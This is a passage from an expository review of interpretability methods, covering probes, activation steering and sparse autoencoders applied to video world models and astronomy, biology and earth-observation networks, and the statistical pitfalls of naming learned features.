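The third finding is the most important for the paper's argument. To measure it, the researchers repeatedly fitted a probe and removed its direction from the activations, until new probes failed. In the layers from the jump until shortly before the output, this procedure found 66 to 136 dimensions for the ball's direction and 7 to 15 for plausibility, out of 1,024. The average angle between the two subspaces was 69 to 75 degrees, which is what chance would produce. A random 136-dimensional subspace contains on average 136/1,024 = 13.3% of any other subspace, and the measured overlap was 12.9% at the layer where direction took up 136 dimensions.

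But a network with a physics engine could give the same result. IntPhys matches its possible and impossible clips, so an object's direction of travel is almost useless for telling them apart. The best probe for plausibility would therefore not use direction of travel, even if the network had used it to predict what should happen next. The mismatch between expected and actual motion is a new quantity, which the network can encode along its own direction in activation space.

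The finding about acceleration is weaker still. All the balls in the acceleration videos started from rest and accelerated steadily, so a ball with twice the acceleration was also twice as fast at every moment, and a probe could predict acceleration perfectly from speed alone. The number of dimensions also partly reflects how often the same information is repeated. An engine that stored fifty noisy copies of an object's direction would look high-dimensional on this test, although direction is a single angle.

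Joseph and colleagues got better evidence by changing the network. They blocked some of the attention between nearby patches in the layers around the jump, then tested what the probes could still decode.

| Blocked attention | R² for direction | Plausibility accuracy | Photograph classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.97 | 78.3% | 33.7% |
| Nearby in time | 0.83 | 51.9% | 30.3% |
| Nearby in space and time | 0.14 | 61.7% | 33.1% |

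In the middle row, direction is still easy to read but plausibility is at chance, so a readable direction is not enough for a plausibility judgement. In the last row, direction can barely be read, yet plausibility remains above chance. Together, these results suggest that direction and plausibility rely on partly different computations. This fits the researchers' view better than the angles do, but it doesn't exclude an engine that keeps its variables in a form these probes can't read.

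They also changed the encoded direction by editing the activations along many probe directions at once. With 20 probes, the reading from a separate probe not used in the editing was within about 12 degrees of the intended direction, compared with 83 degrees before the edit. Editing along a single probe direction had a much smaller effect. The experiment doesn't show that the network uses the information, because only a probe's reading changed, as when Duraphe and colleagues copied activations between galaxies.

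Such experiments need a separate probe to measure the effect of changing the activations. Alam (2026), in *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors*, moved the activations of a small VideoMAE network along the plausibility probe's direction and found that this could change the network's judgement to "impossible" or "possible". But the judgement came from the same probe, whose score must rise when the activations move along its own direction. Alam also reports that edits after layer 5 had no effect, and concludes that the relevant information becomes available at that layer. The probe was applied to layer 5, though, so edits to later layers couldn't have changed its output.

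### Gravity in a video generator

Video generators offer a more direct test because they produce motion we can watch. Like Stable Diffusion, they remove noise in steps, but from a compressed video. *Does Physics Live in the Activations?* (Kneifl, Skalski and colleagues, 2026) examines Wan 2.1, CogVideoX-1.5 and Open-Sora 2.0, three generators that can continue a video from its first frame.

The researchers used the physics simulator Genesis to make 200 clips for each of three scenarios: a ball rolling on a floor, two balls colliding, and a ball flying through the air. This gave them exact values for every physical variable. In the flying scenario, they drew a different strength of gravity for each clip, between 0.14 and 0.26 metres per second squared. This is far weaker than Earth's 9.8 because the ball had to stay in the air for a clip of more than three seconds. They added noise to each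 clip, ran the generator for one step, and fitted linear probes to the activations for the patches around the ball.

As a baseline, Kneifl and colleagues fitted the same kind of probe to the generator's input, which consists of the noisy compressed clip and the clean first frame. The table gives the R² for the activations and for the input when the noise is as strong as the signal. The approach angle is the angle between the two balls' paths before they collide.

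| Variable | Wan: activations | Wan: input | CogVideoX: activations | CogVideoX: input | Open-Sora: activations | Open-Sora: input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling speed | 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Gravity | 0.92 | 0.27 | 0.90 | 0.21 | 0.61 | 0.30 |
| Launch angle | 0.95 | 0.26 | 0.92 | 0.34 | 0.83 | 0.18 |
| Approach angle | 0.54 | −0.05 | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |

Rolling speed is easy to read from the input, so we learn little about the generator from a high score for it. Gravity, however, shows only in how the ball's velocity changes over time, so it can't be read from a single frame. Using activations from only one moment of the clip, Kneifl and colleagues predicted gravity with an R² between 0.41 and 0.81, compared with 0.07 to 0.12 from the clean compressed video at the same moment. The generator must have combined information from several frames and stored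 the result near the ball.

The generators' input must already have contained the strength of gravity, because Kneifl and colleagues drew it at random for each clip and nothing in the network's training could reveal its value. That information was spread over many frames in a form that a linear probe on averaged values couldn't use. Their claim that the generators add information beyond their input therefore can't be literally true of gravity. The generators add the computation that makes its strength easy to read, which is still a substantial finding.

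Choosing the patches around the ball could also reveal the answer, because the choice depends on the ball's true path. The researchers checked this with patches that followed a mirror image of the path. Probes on those patches could still predict direction to some extent, but the patches on the ball were much more informative. Averaging over the whole picture works badly for gravity, with an R² of 0.13 for Wan, probably because the ball covers so little of it.

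The probes also worked to some extent in scenes they had not been fitted on. Kneifl and colleagues replaced the rolling ball with a soda can, changed the floor, moved the camera to the side, and increased the number of colliding balls from two to five. Without adjustment, nearly half of the tests gave an R² below zero. After the researchers used ten clips from the new scene to correct only the scale and offset of the predictions, the median R² was 0.876 for Wan and 0.905 for CogVideoX but 0.295 for Open-Sora. In the original scene, the probes had predicted rolling speed almost as well from Open-Sora as from the other models, so their accuracy there didn't indicate which ones would transfer.

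### Reversing a rolling ball

Kneifl and colleagues tried to change the direction of a rolling ball to test whether the generators use the information that the probes read. They selected starting noise from which a generator produced a video of a ball rolling left. They then ran the generator again from the same noise and, during the early steps, pushed its activations along the probe direction for rolling right. In some of the new videos, the ball rolled right.

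Pushing the activations along the leftward probe direction never made the ball roll right, so just disturbing the activations isn't enough to reverse it. Stating in the prompt that the ball rolls right reversed it in 30% of cases for Wan, 4% for Open-Sora and 1.7% for CogVideoX. Pushing along the rightward direction reversed it more often than the prompt did in all three generators. Unlike the edits to V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE, these edits changed the network's output.

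It is less certain that the edit changed a variable for velocity. The probe direction has a separate set of values for every patch at every moment of the clip. A ball that rolls right appears on the right of the later frames, so the direction may contain something like a faint drawing of where the ball should be at each moment. When the researchers instead added one and the same set of values to all patches, the steering failed. They also had no usable steering for speed, gravity or momentum. Gravity is therefore decodable in these generators, but nobody has shown that they use it. (Whether their videos obey the right law of motion is a further question.)

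### Why V-JEPA 2 does so much worse on IntPhys2

V-JEPA 2 scores high on IntPhys but not on IntPhys2. Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026), in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims in Video World Models?*, fitted linear probes to the largest V-JEPA 2 and tested them on scenes not used in the fitting. The probes classified videos as possible or impossible correctly 57.9% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. They identified whether a video had its original colours, shifted hues, reduced brightness or recoloured objects 97.7% of the time, where guessing gives 25%.

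| Probe fitted to | Appearance | Possible or impossible |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2 | 97.7% | 57.9% |
| VideoMAE-v2 | 95.3% | 49.2% |
| Simple pixel statistics | 79.1% | 50.0% |

The appearance and physics tasks differ greatly in difficulty, and a short list of pixel statistics already gets 79% on appearance. The contrast between 98% and 58% therefore doesn't mean that V-JEPA 2 contains more information about colour than about physics. V-JEPA 2 has some information about physical possibility that the pixel statistics lack, but not much that a linear probe can use. On the unaltered videos alone, its accuracy was only 54.8%, and its lead over the pixel statistics could be due to chance.

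Surprise scores fall in the same way, so probing does not explain the drop. V-JEPA scored 98% on IntPhys, and its successor V-JEPA 2 scores 57.5% on IntPhys2. Camera motion does not explain the drop either, because V-JEPA 2 scores higher with a moving camera (62.4%) than with a fixed one (54.8%). It does no better on the pairs that the benchmark rates as easy.

Results may differ between studies partly because of how they split videos into training and test sets. Alam's probes reached 69.8% on IntPhys at the first layer of a small VideoMAE, while Joseph and colleagues found accuracy near chance in the early layers of V-JEPA 2. Joseph and colleagues kept related clips in the same set. Alam apparently didn't, so the probes could have been tested on scenes nearly identical to ones in their training data. The split can't explain why surprise scores drop between benchmarks, because those scores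 need no training on labelled clips.

A more likely explanation is that the benchmarks leave different shortcuts open. In LikePhys, a violation often makes the motion unusual, as when a ball bounces higher than it should, and a measure of irregular motion can detect that. IntPhys2 groups its videos so that an ending that is possible with one arrangement of screens is impossible with another. A method that responds only to the motion will be right in one arrangement and wrong in the other. GEOPHYS's single-network scores fit this explanation, falling from about 79% on LikePhys to about 60% on IntPhys2.

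Hristov and colleagues showed the effect clearly with a small test. A ball falls towards either a solid platform or an opening, then either stops at that height or keeps falling.

| | Ball stops | Ball keeps falling |
|---|---|---|
| Solid platform | Possible | Impossible |
| Opening | Impossible | Possible |

They rendered 256 versions of these four cases, showed V-JEPA 2 the first 12 frames, and measured its prediction error on the remaining 36. The error was higher on average when the ball stopped, whether or not there was anything to stop it. They then used separate clips to set a single error threshold and classified any clip above it as impossible. This gave 80.7% accuracy for the openings, 27.1% for the platforms, and 53.9% overall. V-JEPA 2 would have seemed good at detecting impossible events if the benchmark had contained only openings.

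## Can a single learned feature stand for a physical variable?

Researchers using a probe choose a variable, such as mass or gravity, and look for it in the network's activations. They can also work in the opposite direction, first finding the network's features without any labels and then asking what each one stands for. This is hard because a unit's activation rarely depends on only one property, such as a galaxy's mass.

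One reason is the mixing described earlier, since a network can do equally well with one unit for size plus brightness and another for size minus brightness. Another is that a network may have more features to store than units. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) studies small networks with this constraint, such as ones that must store five features in two units. If each feature is present only rarely, the features can share units with little interference, an arrangement called superposition.

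Take a made-up layer with two units and three things to record about a galaxy. Spiral arms push the activations along (1, 0), a dust lane along (−0.5, 0.87), and glare from a nearby star along (−0.5, −0.87). Unit 1 rises with spiral arms and falls with dust or glare, while unit 2 rises with dust and falls with glare. Neither unit has a single meaning, but each of the three directions does. (Units with several meanings don't prove superposition, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out. Mixing can happen even when there are enough units.)

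### How a sparse autoencoder separates features

A sparse autoencoder is a second, small network that tries to recover such directions from the activations of a frozen network. An encoder turns the activations x into a longer list z, with one number for each feature, and a decoder rebuilds x from z. Beattie, Stevens and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders*, use this standard form:

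z = ReLU(W_enc(x − b) + c)

x̂ = W_dec z + b

loss = |x − x̂|² + λ Σ|zⱼ|

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and b and c are learned offsets. Each column of W_dec is the direction that one feature adds to the reconstructed activations. The first term of the loss is the reconstruction error. The second, an L1 penalty, pushes most entries of z to zero, so that only a few features represent each picture. Instead of using this penalty, top-k autoencoders keep only the k largest entries of z.

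Suppose an autoencoder has learned the three directions above and uses them in both its encoder and its decoder, with zero offsets.

| Galaxy | x | Before ReLU | z | x̂ | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dust lane of strength 2 | (−1, 1.73) | −1, 2, −1 | 0, 2, 0 | (−1, 1.73) | 0 |
| Arms of strength 2, dust of strength 1 | (1.5, 0.87) | 1.5, 0, −1.5 | 1.5, 0, 0 | (1.5, 0) | 0.75 |

When the dust lane appears alone, the autoencoder recovers it exactly, but it misses the dust lane when the galaxy also has spiral arms. The code (2, 1, 0) would have rebuilt the second galaxy perfectly, but this simple encoder can't produce it. The method therefore works best when few features are present at once.

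The L1 penalty also makes feature values slightly too low. With λ = 0.2, the correct code of 2 for the first galaxy has a loss of 0.40, while a code of 1.9 has a loss of 0.01 + 0.38 = 0.39. Top-k autoencoders avoid this because they have no L1 penalty.

### From a number to a name

The features come without names, so researchers usually name one by looking at the images that activate it most strongly and calculating its correlations with catalogue variables. Those images show only the top of the feature's range, so they may not reveal what it does for ordinary galaxies. Correlations can't separate quantities that rise together, and with many features and variables, some correlations will arise by chance.

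The same difficulty appears in *Minuet*, which doesn't use a sparse autoencoder. Of its five numbers, the one that correlates most with stellar mass also correlates most with star formation rate, so it could be labeled as either. Redshift correlates strongly with all five, so no single number stands for it.

Wu and Walmsley applied sparse autoencoders to two networks for Euclid galaxies: their patch-filling network and a version of Zoobot trained further on 170,000 labelled Euclid images. They used a "Matryoshka" autoencoder, which is trained to rebuild the network's activations from its first 64 features alone and from progressively larger groups. This favours broad early features and more specific later ones.

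They compared the results with principal component analysis (PCA), the usual way to rank perpendicular directions by how widely the galaxies spread along them. For each feature, they calculated rank correlations with the labels from Galaxy Zoo, where volunteers classify galaxy shapes, and kept the strongest. The table shows the average absolute value of these correlations. The "top" features are those with the largest spread for PCA and the most frequent activation for the autoencoder.

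| Features | Zoobot | Patch-filling network |
|---|---|---|
| PCA, top 5 | 0.618 | 0.455 |
| Sparse autoencoder, top 5 | 0.402 | 0.589 |
| PCA, top 64 | 0.176 | 0.434 |
| Sparse autoencoder, top 64 | 0.296 | 0.523 |

For Zoobot, PCA does better on the first five features. The first PCA component separates smooth galaxies from those with disks or other features, with a correlation of about 0.87. Volunteers classify galaxies by this distinction first, and training on their answers probably makes it dominate Zoobot's activations. PCA can find such a prominent distinction without sparsity. Later components must be perpendicular to all the earlier ones, and Wu and Walmsley could no longer identify components after about the 30th.

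The autoencoder also found features in Zoobot that the Galaxy Zoo questions don't cover, including dust lanes in edge-on disks and elliptical galaxies with bluer companions. Wu and Walmsley recognised these by looking at the images. This step was needed because, as they note, a feature that the labels can't predict may be new or may simply respond to several unrelated things.

The patch-filling network's higher scores mostly reflect the imaging faults mentioned earlier, so they don't mean that it describes galaxies better. The two networks were also tested on different samples, of 2,378 and 76,061 galaxies, which may explain part of the gap.

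An autoencoder's feature can match one label and no others even when the autoencoder has learned no meaningful directions, so such a match alone doesn't justify naming the feature after the label. In *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Benson, Yang and Reichstein (2026) studied AlphaEarth, a network that describes each 10-metre patch of the Earth's surface with 64 numbers. They compared these numbers and the autoencoder's features with 20 groups of concepts from existing maps, such as water and cropland. A typical one of the 64 numbers matched 12 groups, while 88% of the autoencoder's features matched at most one, and most matched none.

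Benson and colleagues then trained an autoencoder with fixed, random decoder directions, so that only its encoder could learn. Its features were about as selective as those with learned directions, so selectivity comes largely from forcing most features to be zero. Learned directions did improve reconstruction, leaving one-eighth as much of the variation unexplained. Wu and Walmsley compared their features with PCA and with random numbers, but not with a dictionary of random directions.

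### A formula for metallicity

Researchers can also build sparsity into a network from the start instead of taking apart a finished one. In *Insights on Galaxy Evolution from Interpretable Sparse Feature Networks*, Wu (2025) trained an image network with 512 features in its last hidden layer and kept only the four strongest active for each galaxy. The output is a weighted sum of those four features. Unlike the self-supervised networks, this one learned directly from physical quantities. One version predicted the brightness of four spectral lines, and another predicted gas metallicity, a logarithmic measure of the oxygen-to-hydrogen ratio in a galaxy's gas.

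Two features were enough to predict metallicity:

metallicity ≈ b + w₆₁a₆₁ − w₂₅₆a₂₅₆,

where a₆₁ and a₂₅₆ are the activations of features 61 and 256, and b and the positive weights w come from training. The typical error was 0.087, compared with a spread of 0.207 among the galaxies, which corresponds to an R² of about 0.82. An ordinary image network reaches an error of 0.085, so sparsity cost almost no accuracy. The two features also have a direct effect on the output, because the output is calculated from them.

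Wu also tried to predict metallicity from the first two principal components of an ordinary network trained on the same task, and got an error of 0.175. The ordinary network still has a metallicity direction, because its output is also a weighted sum of its last layer, and the weights define a direction that predicts metallicity as well as the network does. The first two components miss this direction because the activations vary more in other directions. The PCA figures are also odd, since adding a third component raised the error to 0.203, which should hardly ever happen with a least-squares fit to so many galaxies. The advantage of the sparse network is that people can look at its two features separately.

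Feature 61 responds to red, face-on galaxies with bright cores and raises the predicted metallicity, while Feature 256 responds to blue, edge-on disks and lowers it. Blue colour is a reasonable clue to low metallicity, since blue galaxies tend to be less massive and to have less oxygen in their gas, but a disk's tilt towards us is unrelated to the composition of its gas.

The explanation lies in how astronomers measured the metallicities. The Sloan Digital Sky Survey collected each galaxy's spectrum through an optical fibre that doesn't cover the whole galaxy. The outskirts of a disk usually have lower metallicity than its centre. The fibre collects light from both the centre and the outskirts of an edge-on disk, but misses the outskirts of a face-on disk. Wu cites earlier astronomers who identified this bias, and concludes that the network learned it.

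If two galaxies differed only in tilt, both the formula and the catalogue would tend to give the edge-on one a lower metallicity. Testing on held-out galaxies can't reveal this bias, because their labels share it. Feature 256 therefore helps predict the catalogue's values but can't stand for the metallicity of the gas. A better check would be to retrain on metallicities measured over whole galaxies. If the weight on feature 256 shrank, the decrease would show how much of the weight came from the fibre.

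Two features in the network for spectral lines are also hard to name after a single physical variable. Wu interprets one, which responds to red elliptical galaxies, as a sign of old stars, high mass and high metallicity. The other responds to blue, irregular galaxies and goes with low mass, low metallicity and active star formation. Each feature picks out a recognisable type of galaxy, and each type has typical values for several physical variables, so calling the first feature "the mass feature" would be no more accurate than calling it "the age feature".

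### Testing the method on known traits

If an autoencoder finds something new, there are no existing labels to check it against. Beattie and colleagues therefore tested whether autoencoders could rediscover things that experts had already described. They trained autoencoders with up to 16,384 features on DINOv3's activations without labels, then used labels to find the best feature for each known category.

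On photographs of everyday scenes, a category counted as found if its best feature reached an average precision of 0.3. Average precision measures how well a feature ranks patches that show the category above those that don't, and is 1 for a perfect ranking. The basic autoencoder found 26% of categories, compared with 8% for PCA and 3% for a method that sorts patches into 16,384 clusters. A Matryoshka top-k version of the autoencoder found 58%. The autoencoder had far more features to choose from than PCA, but clustering did poorly even with 16,384 candidates, so having many candidates isn't enough.

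They then trained on 56,300 pictures of fish and tested on 4,600 others in which people had outlined ten body parts. By the same standard, the autoencoder found 70% of the parts. It did worse on parts that cover few patches, which is a drawback for science because rare structures are often the interesting ones.

The butterfly experiment was closer to how a biologist might use the method. Some subspecies of *Heliconius erato* and *Heliconius melpomene* have evolved to look almost identical, but specialists can tell them apart by small differences in their wings. Beattie and colleagues ranked features by how well they separated the two species:

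selectivity = 2 × |P − 0.5|,

where P is the probability that a random butterfly of one species activates the feature more strongly than a random butterfly of the other. A P of 0.9 gives a selectivity of 0.8. In all three pairs they studied, the top-ranked feature corresponded to a known diagnostic trait, such as the shape of the rays on the hindwing. Of the top five features for each pair, between three and five did. One feature even exposed a labelling error: the supposed *melpomene* that activated it most strongly was really an *erato*.

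The ranking step used species labels, and the specialist who judged the features was one of the researchers. They say the results validate a tool and are not biological discoveries. Most of the known traits were parts or patterns that are either present or absent, whereas mass, depth and speed vary continuously.

### Why a continuous quantity may need several features

The direction of a rolling ball can take any value around a circle. If a network encodes it as a circle in activation space, an autoencoder can cover the circle with several features, each active for a limited range of directions. The ball's direction then corresponds to the whole group of features rather than to any single one. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) reports an autoencoder covering a circle this way in a toy experiment, where using more features slightly reduced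 the loss.

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, distinguish this "tiling" from a more compact solution, in which a small group of features is active together and spans the whole curve. They found that autoencoders applied to language models tend to produce an untidy mixture of the two. Mass could also be tiled, with some features for light blue galaxies and others for heavy red ones.

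Depth seems to be split among features that respond to different visual cues. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) removes particular cues from photographs to examine the features in a DINO network that contribute most to depth estimates. Some features depended on converging lines, some on shadows, and others on changes between coarse and fine texture. Some combined several cues. A probe can add these features together to estimate depth, even if no single feature stands for it.

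### The same data, different features

A more basic problem with naming features is that an autoencoder can learn different ones depending on its random starting weights, which are set by a number called the seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only the seed and got substantially different features. Their experiments were on language models, where most of this research has taken place. For an autoencoder with about 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features reappeared with another seed.

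Paulo and Belrose matched the features of two autoencoders one to one, making the paired directions as similar as possible overall. They did this separately for the encoder and the decoder. They counted a feature as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner and both cosines were at least 0.7. On the smaller model Pythia 160M, 42% of features were shared. Across nine seeds, about 35% of an autoencoder's features appeared in none of the other eight. Some of these had clear meanings, so a feature that is easy to interpret may still depend on the seed.

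Image networks have the same problem. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) paired features from sparse autoencoders trained with different random seeds on DINOv2 and SigLIP, a network that matches pictures with text. Removing a feature had nearly the same effect on the output as removing its partner for 12%, 41% and 70% of pairs in three setups. The share was zero when one autoencoder's decoder directions stayed random. *A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model* reports that the success rate of using such features to correct AION-1's output varied by up to 18 percentage points when only the seed changed.

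One proposed remedy, the "archetypal" autoencoder, restricts each direction to a weighted average of typical activations from the data. It seemed far more stable across training runs, but Brzozowski and Chung (2026) found in *Ablating Archetypes* that the runs in the original comparison had all started from the same directions. When they varied the starting directions on a language model, the archetypal autoencoder was less consistent than an ordinary top-k autoencoder.

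If a feature correlates with mass in one autoencoder but has no counterpart in another, it reflects one training run and shouldn't be called the network's mass feature. Wu and Walmsley report no comparison across seeds, so we don't know whether their dust-lane feature would appear with a different seed. Wu retrained the metallicity network three times and got almost the same error each time, but similar accuracy doesn't show that the network learned the same features. Beattie and colleagues have somewhat better evidence, because features similar to their top-ranked ones also ranked highly in their other autoencoders.

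### Are groups of features more stable?

Features can change between runs even when the underlying structure doesn't. Suppose a network encodes the ball's direction as a circle, and an autoencoder covers it with three features 120 degrees apart. If all directions are equally common, another run could learn features rotated by 60 degrees with exactly the same loss. Each feature would then have a cosine similarity of 0.5 with its closest counterpart, so by Paulo and Belrose's rule none would be shared, even though both sets span the same plane.

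Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found evidence for this explanation by training 96 autoencoders on the language model GPT-2. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, while about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. Removing unstable features, which rarely reappeared individually, had little effect on the autoencoders' reconstructions or on GPT-2's predictions. However, the subspace these features spanned in one run closely matched the subspace in other runs.

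Gerasimov and colleagues also built artificial data with 100 known directions in a 32-dimensional space, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The autoencoders recovered the other 80 almost perfectly in every run, but features for the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. This shows that the explanation can work, but they say it doesn't prove that all instability in real networks has the same cause.

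The subspace in GPT-2 is also large. By their measure, the unstable features take up about 60% of the layer's dimensions, so a random subspace of that size would contain about 60% of any other subspace on average. Saying that the subspace is stable is therefore much less specific than saying that mass occupies a particular group of two or three directions. To support the narrower claim, researchers would have to find that group with one seed and show that it predicts mass equally well with other seeds.

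A linear probe is simpler than a sparse autoencoder for a variable that already has labels. Ridge regression has a unique solution for a given set of galaxies and penalty, so the direction it finds for mass doesn't depend on a random seed. Sparse autoencoders are more useful for finding variables that nobody has labelled, but the seed also matters most in that case.

Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues (2026), in *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model*, set a stricter standard for naming features in a network trained on data from the IceCube neutrino detector. A feature's match to a physical variable had to hold on held-out data, remain after controlling for other quantities that could explain it, and recur in separately trained autoencoders. The network's estimate of a neutrino's direction still barely depended on the features that passed.

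## When is a correlation with a physical variable misleading?

A strong correlation with mass was not enough in the neutrino study, because a feature can correlate with mass for reasons that have little to do with it. The feature may match by chance because it was picked as the best of thousands, or it may follow a third quantity that rises with mass. A probe may also have learned to compute the variable itself instead of reading it from the network, or it may score just as well on the untrained network. Checking for one of these problems usually doesn't rule out the others.

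### The best of 50,000 correlations

Suppose an autoencoder has 5,000 features and a researcher correlates each with 10 physical variables over 100 galaxy images. That makes 50,000 correlations. Even if no feature is related to any variable, each correlation will differ from zero by chance, typically by about 1/√100 = 0.1. The largest of the 50,000 will be much bigger.

To estimate it, we need the value that a single chance correlation exceeds, in either direction, once in 50,000 times. On a bell curve this is 4.26 standard deviations from the average. A standard formula due to Fisher converts it to a correlation for n images:

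r ≈ tanh(4.26/√(n − 3)) = tanh(4.26/√97) = tanh(0.433) ≈ 0.41.

(The tanh function barely changes small numbers and keeps the result below 1.) A researcher who reports only the strongest match could therefore find a correlation of about 0.4 in pure noise.

The calculation assumes that the tests are independent, but real features and variables overlap. Even if the overlap left the equivalent of only 5,000 independent tests, the strongest chance correlation would still be about 0.36. Using more images reduces the strongest chance correlation much more, to 0.13 with 1,000 images and 0.04 with 10,000.

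A single galaxy can make a feature that rarely fires (has an activation above zero) correlate with mass. If a feature fires on only one of the 100 images, its correlation with mass is the number of standard deviations between that galaxy's mass and the average, divided by √99. The heaviest of 100 galaxies might be 2.5 standard deviations above the average on a logarithmic scale, which gives a correlation of 0.25, but a single giant galaxy might be 6 standard deviations above it on an ordinary scale, which gives 0.60. If each of the 5,000 features fired on one random image, about 50 would fire on the giant and appear to encode mass. Taking the logarithm of mass or using a rank correlation limits the influence of a single galaxy.

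The usual remedy is to choose the strongest feature on one set of images and test it on another. Over 100 new images, a single feature chosen in advance has only about a 5% chance of correlating beyond ±0.2 by luck, so a match that arose from noise will usually fail the second test. Researchers without spare images can raise the threshold instead. With 100 images and 50,000 tests, they would need to require a correlation of about 0.46 to keep the risk of any false match below 5%.

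*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed a dead salmon photographs of people in social situations while scanning its brain. A standard analysis found apparent responses in the brain because it did not correct for the number of places tested. The paper reproduces this mistake with a language model whose weights are random. Without a correction, some of the main directions of the model's activations have a statistically significant correlation with whether a film review is positive. The paper treats this as the easy case because a correction removes the false result. In the harder cases, an effect is large compared with chance but no larger than in a random network.

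### Number detectors in a network trained on photographs

A well-known dispute about counting involves several of these problems. In *Number detectors spontaneously emerge in a deep neural network*, Nasr, Viswanathan and Nieder (2019) trained a convolutional network to name the objects in photographs, then showed it 336 pictures of 1 to 30 dots. The pictures came in three styles: one varied the size and spacing of the dots at random, one kept their total area and density constant, and one used other shapes within an outline of constant area.

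A unit counted as number-selective if its activation depended on the number of dots at p < 0.01, meaning that chance alone would produce an effect this large less than 1% of the time. Style also had to have no significant effect, alone or in combination with number. Of the 37,632 units in the final layer, 3,601 (9.6%) met both criteria.

Zhang and Wu (2020), in *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks*, objected that Nasr and colleagues had used far too few pictures for so many units: 336 in total, or seven for each combination of number and style. With 20 pictures per combination, the share of number-selective units fell to about 2%, and with 80 it fell to zero. Zhang and Wu concluded that the network had no number sense and that the earlier result came from the small sample.

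The requirement that units show no significant effect of style is a more likely cause of these figures than chance alone. About 1% of units unrelated to number should pass a test at p < 0.01 by chance, however many pictures there are. That would be about 376 units instead of 3,601, and the share wouldn't fall to zero with more pictures. But a unit that responds to number and slightly to dot size can pass the style requirement with 336 pictures because the effect of size is too small to detect. With more pictures that effect becomes significant, and the unit fails. The units that passed with 336 pictures probably responded to a mixture of number and other visual properties.

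Units can meet the criterion. When Zhang and Wu trained a network of the same design to count dots, 68.4% of its units passed, and about 60% still passed with 100 pictures for each combination.

### Removing the effect of a third quantity

The three styles of picture were meant to deal with confounders. Testolin, Dolfi and colleagues (2020) note in *Visual sense of number vs. sense of magnitude in humans and machines* that density and area usually vary with number. Researchers who draw their own pictures can vary these properties independently and measure what each contributes. *Perception of visual numerosity in humans and machines* (2019) reports that number was the main influence on the networks' choices between dot pictures, but that the other properties also had a significant effect.

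Astronomers can't redraw galaxies, so they have to adjust for confounders statistically. The partial correlation between a feature f and mass m, given luminosity L, is the correlation that remains after removing from each the part that a straight line in L can predict:

r(f, m given L) = [r(f, m) − r(f, L) · r(L, m)] / √[(1 − r(f, L)²)(1 − r(L, m)²)].

Suppose a feature correlates at 0.72 with mass and at 0.80 with luminosity, and luminosity correlates at 0.90 with mass. The numerator of the partial correlation between the feature and mass, controlling for luminosity, is 0.72 − 0.80 × 0.90 = 0, so the partial correlation is also 0. This is what we would expect from a feature that follows luminosity and carries no other information about mass. If the feature's correlation with mass were 0.80 instead, the numerator would be 0.08 and the denominator 0.26, giving a partial correlation of 0.31.

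The adjustment works fully only if luminosity is measured well. Suppose random errors in the catalogue's luminosities reduce their correlation with the true values to 0.95. The feature's correlation with luminosity then falls to 0.76, and mass's correlation with luminosity falls to 0.855. The partial correlation rises from 0 to 0.21, although the feature hasn't changed. Nonlinear relationships can also produce a nonzero partial correlation. These effects might account for some of the weak signal that Duraphe and colleagues found for leftover mass.

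### When the adjustment removes a real connection

Whether a partial correlation of zero means the feature has nothing to do with mass depends on why luminosity and mass are related.

Distance is a confounder because it changes how a galaxy looks and, through Malmquist bias, which masses appear in the catalogue. Adjusting for distance removes a correlation that doesn't come from mass. But mass affects the image largely through luminosity, since a galaxy's stars produce its light. Adjusting for luminosity therefore removes much of the evidence a network could have used to learn about mass.

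Similarly, a bathroom scale measures weight by how far a person compresses its spring. Among people who compress the spring equally, the reading doesn't correlate with weight, but the scale still measures weight.

The compression of a spring is a good measure of weight only when hardly anything else compresses the spring. A galaxy's luminosity depends on its mass but also on the age of its stars, since a young population gives off much more light for its mass than an old one. If two galaxies had equal mass, a feature that followed luminosity would be higher for the one with younger stars. The feature would be a usable estimate of mass in a survey of similar galaxies but a bad one elsewhere.

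The three correlations could be the same whether luminosity is a confounder or the means by which mass affects the image. Choosing what to adjust for therefore requires knowledge of galaxies as well as statistics. Researchers can also look for galaxies whose mass and luminosity don't follow the usual relationship, such as low-mass galaxies that are unusually bright.

### How much the probe learns by itself

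Probes can mislead in a way that simple correlations can't, because they are trained. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can learn without help from the structure it is meant to detect. They trained probes to predict each word's part of speech, such as noun or verb, from a language network's activations. They also trained probes on a control task, in which they gave each distinct word a random part of speech that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. No rule of grammar predicts these labels, so a probe has to memorise them word by word. Hewitt and Liang defined selectivity as accuracy on the real labels minus accuracy on the random ones.

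| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe is only 0.1 points more accurate than the linear one on the real labels, but it is far better at memorising. Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. The linear probe was more accurate on the network's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6), but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). It may be slightly more accurate on the first layer because that layer makes it easier to tell which word is present.

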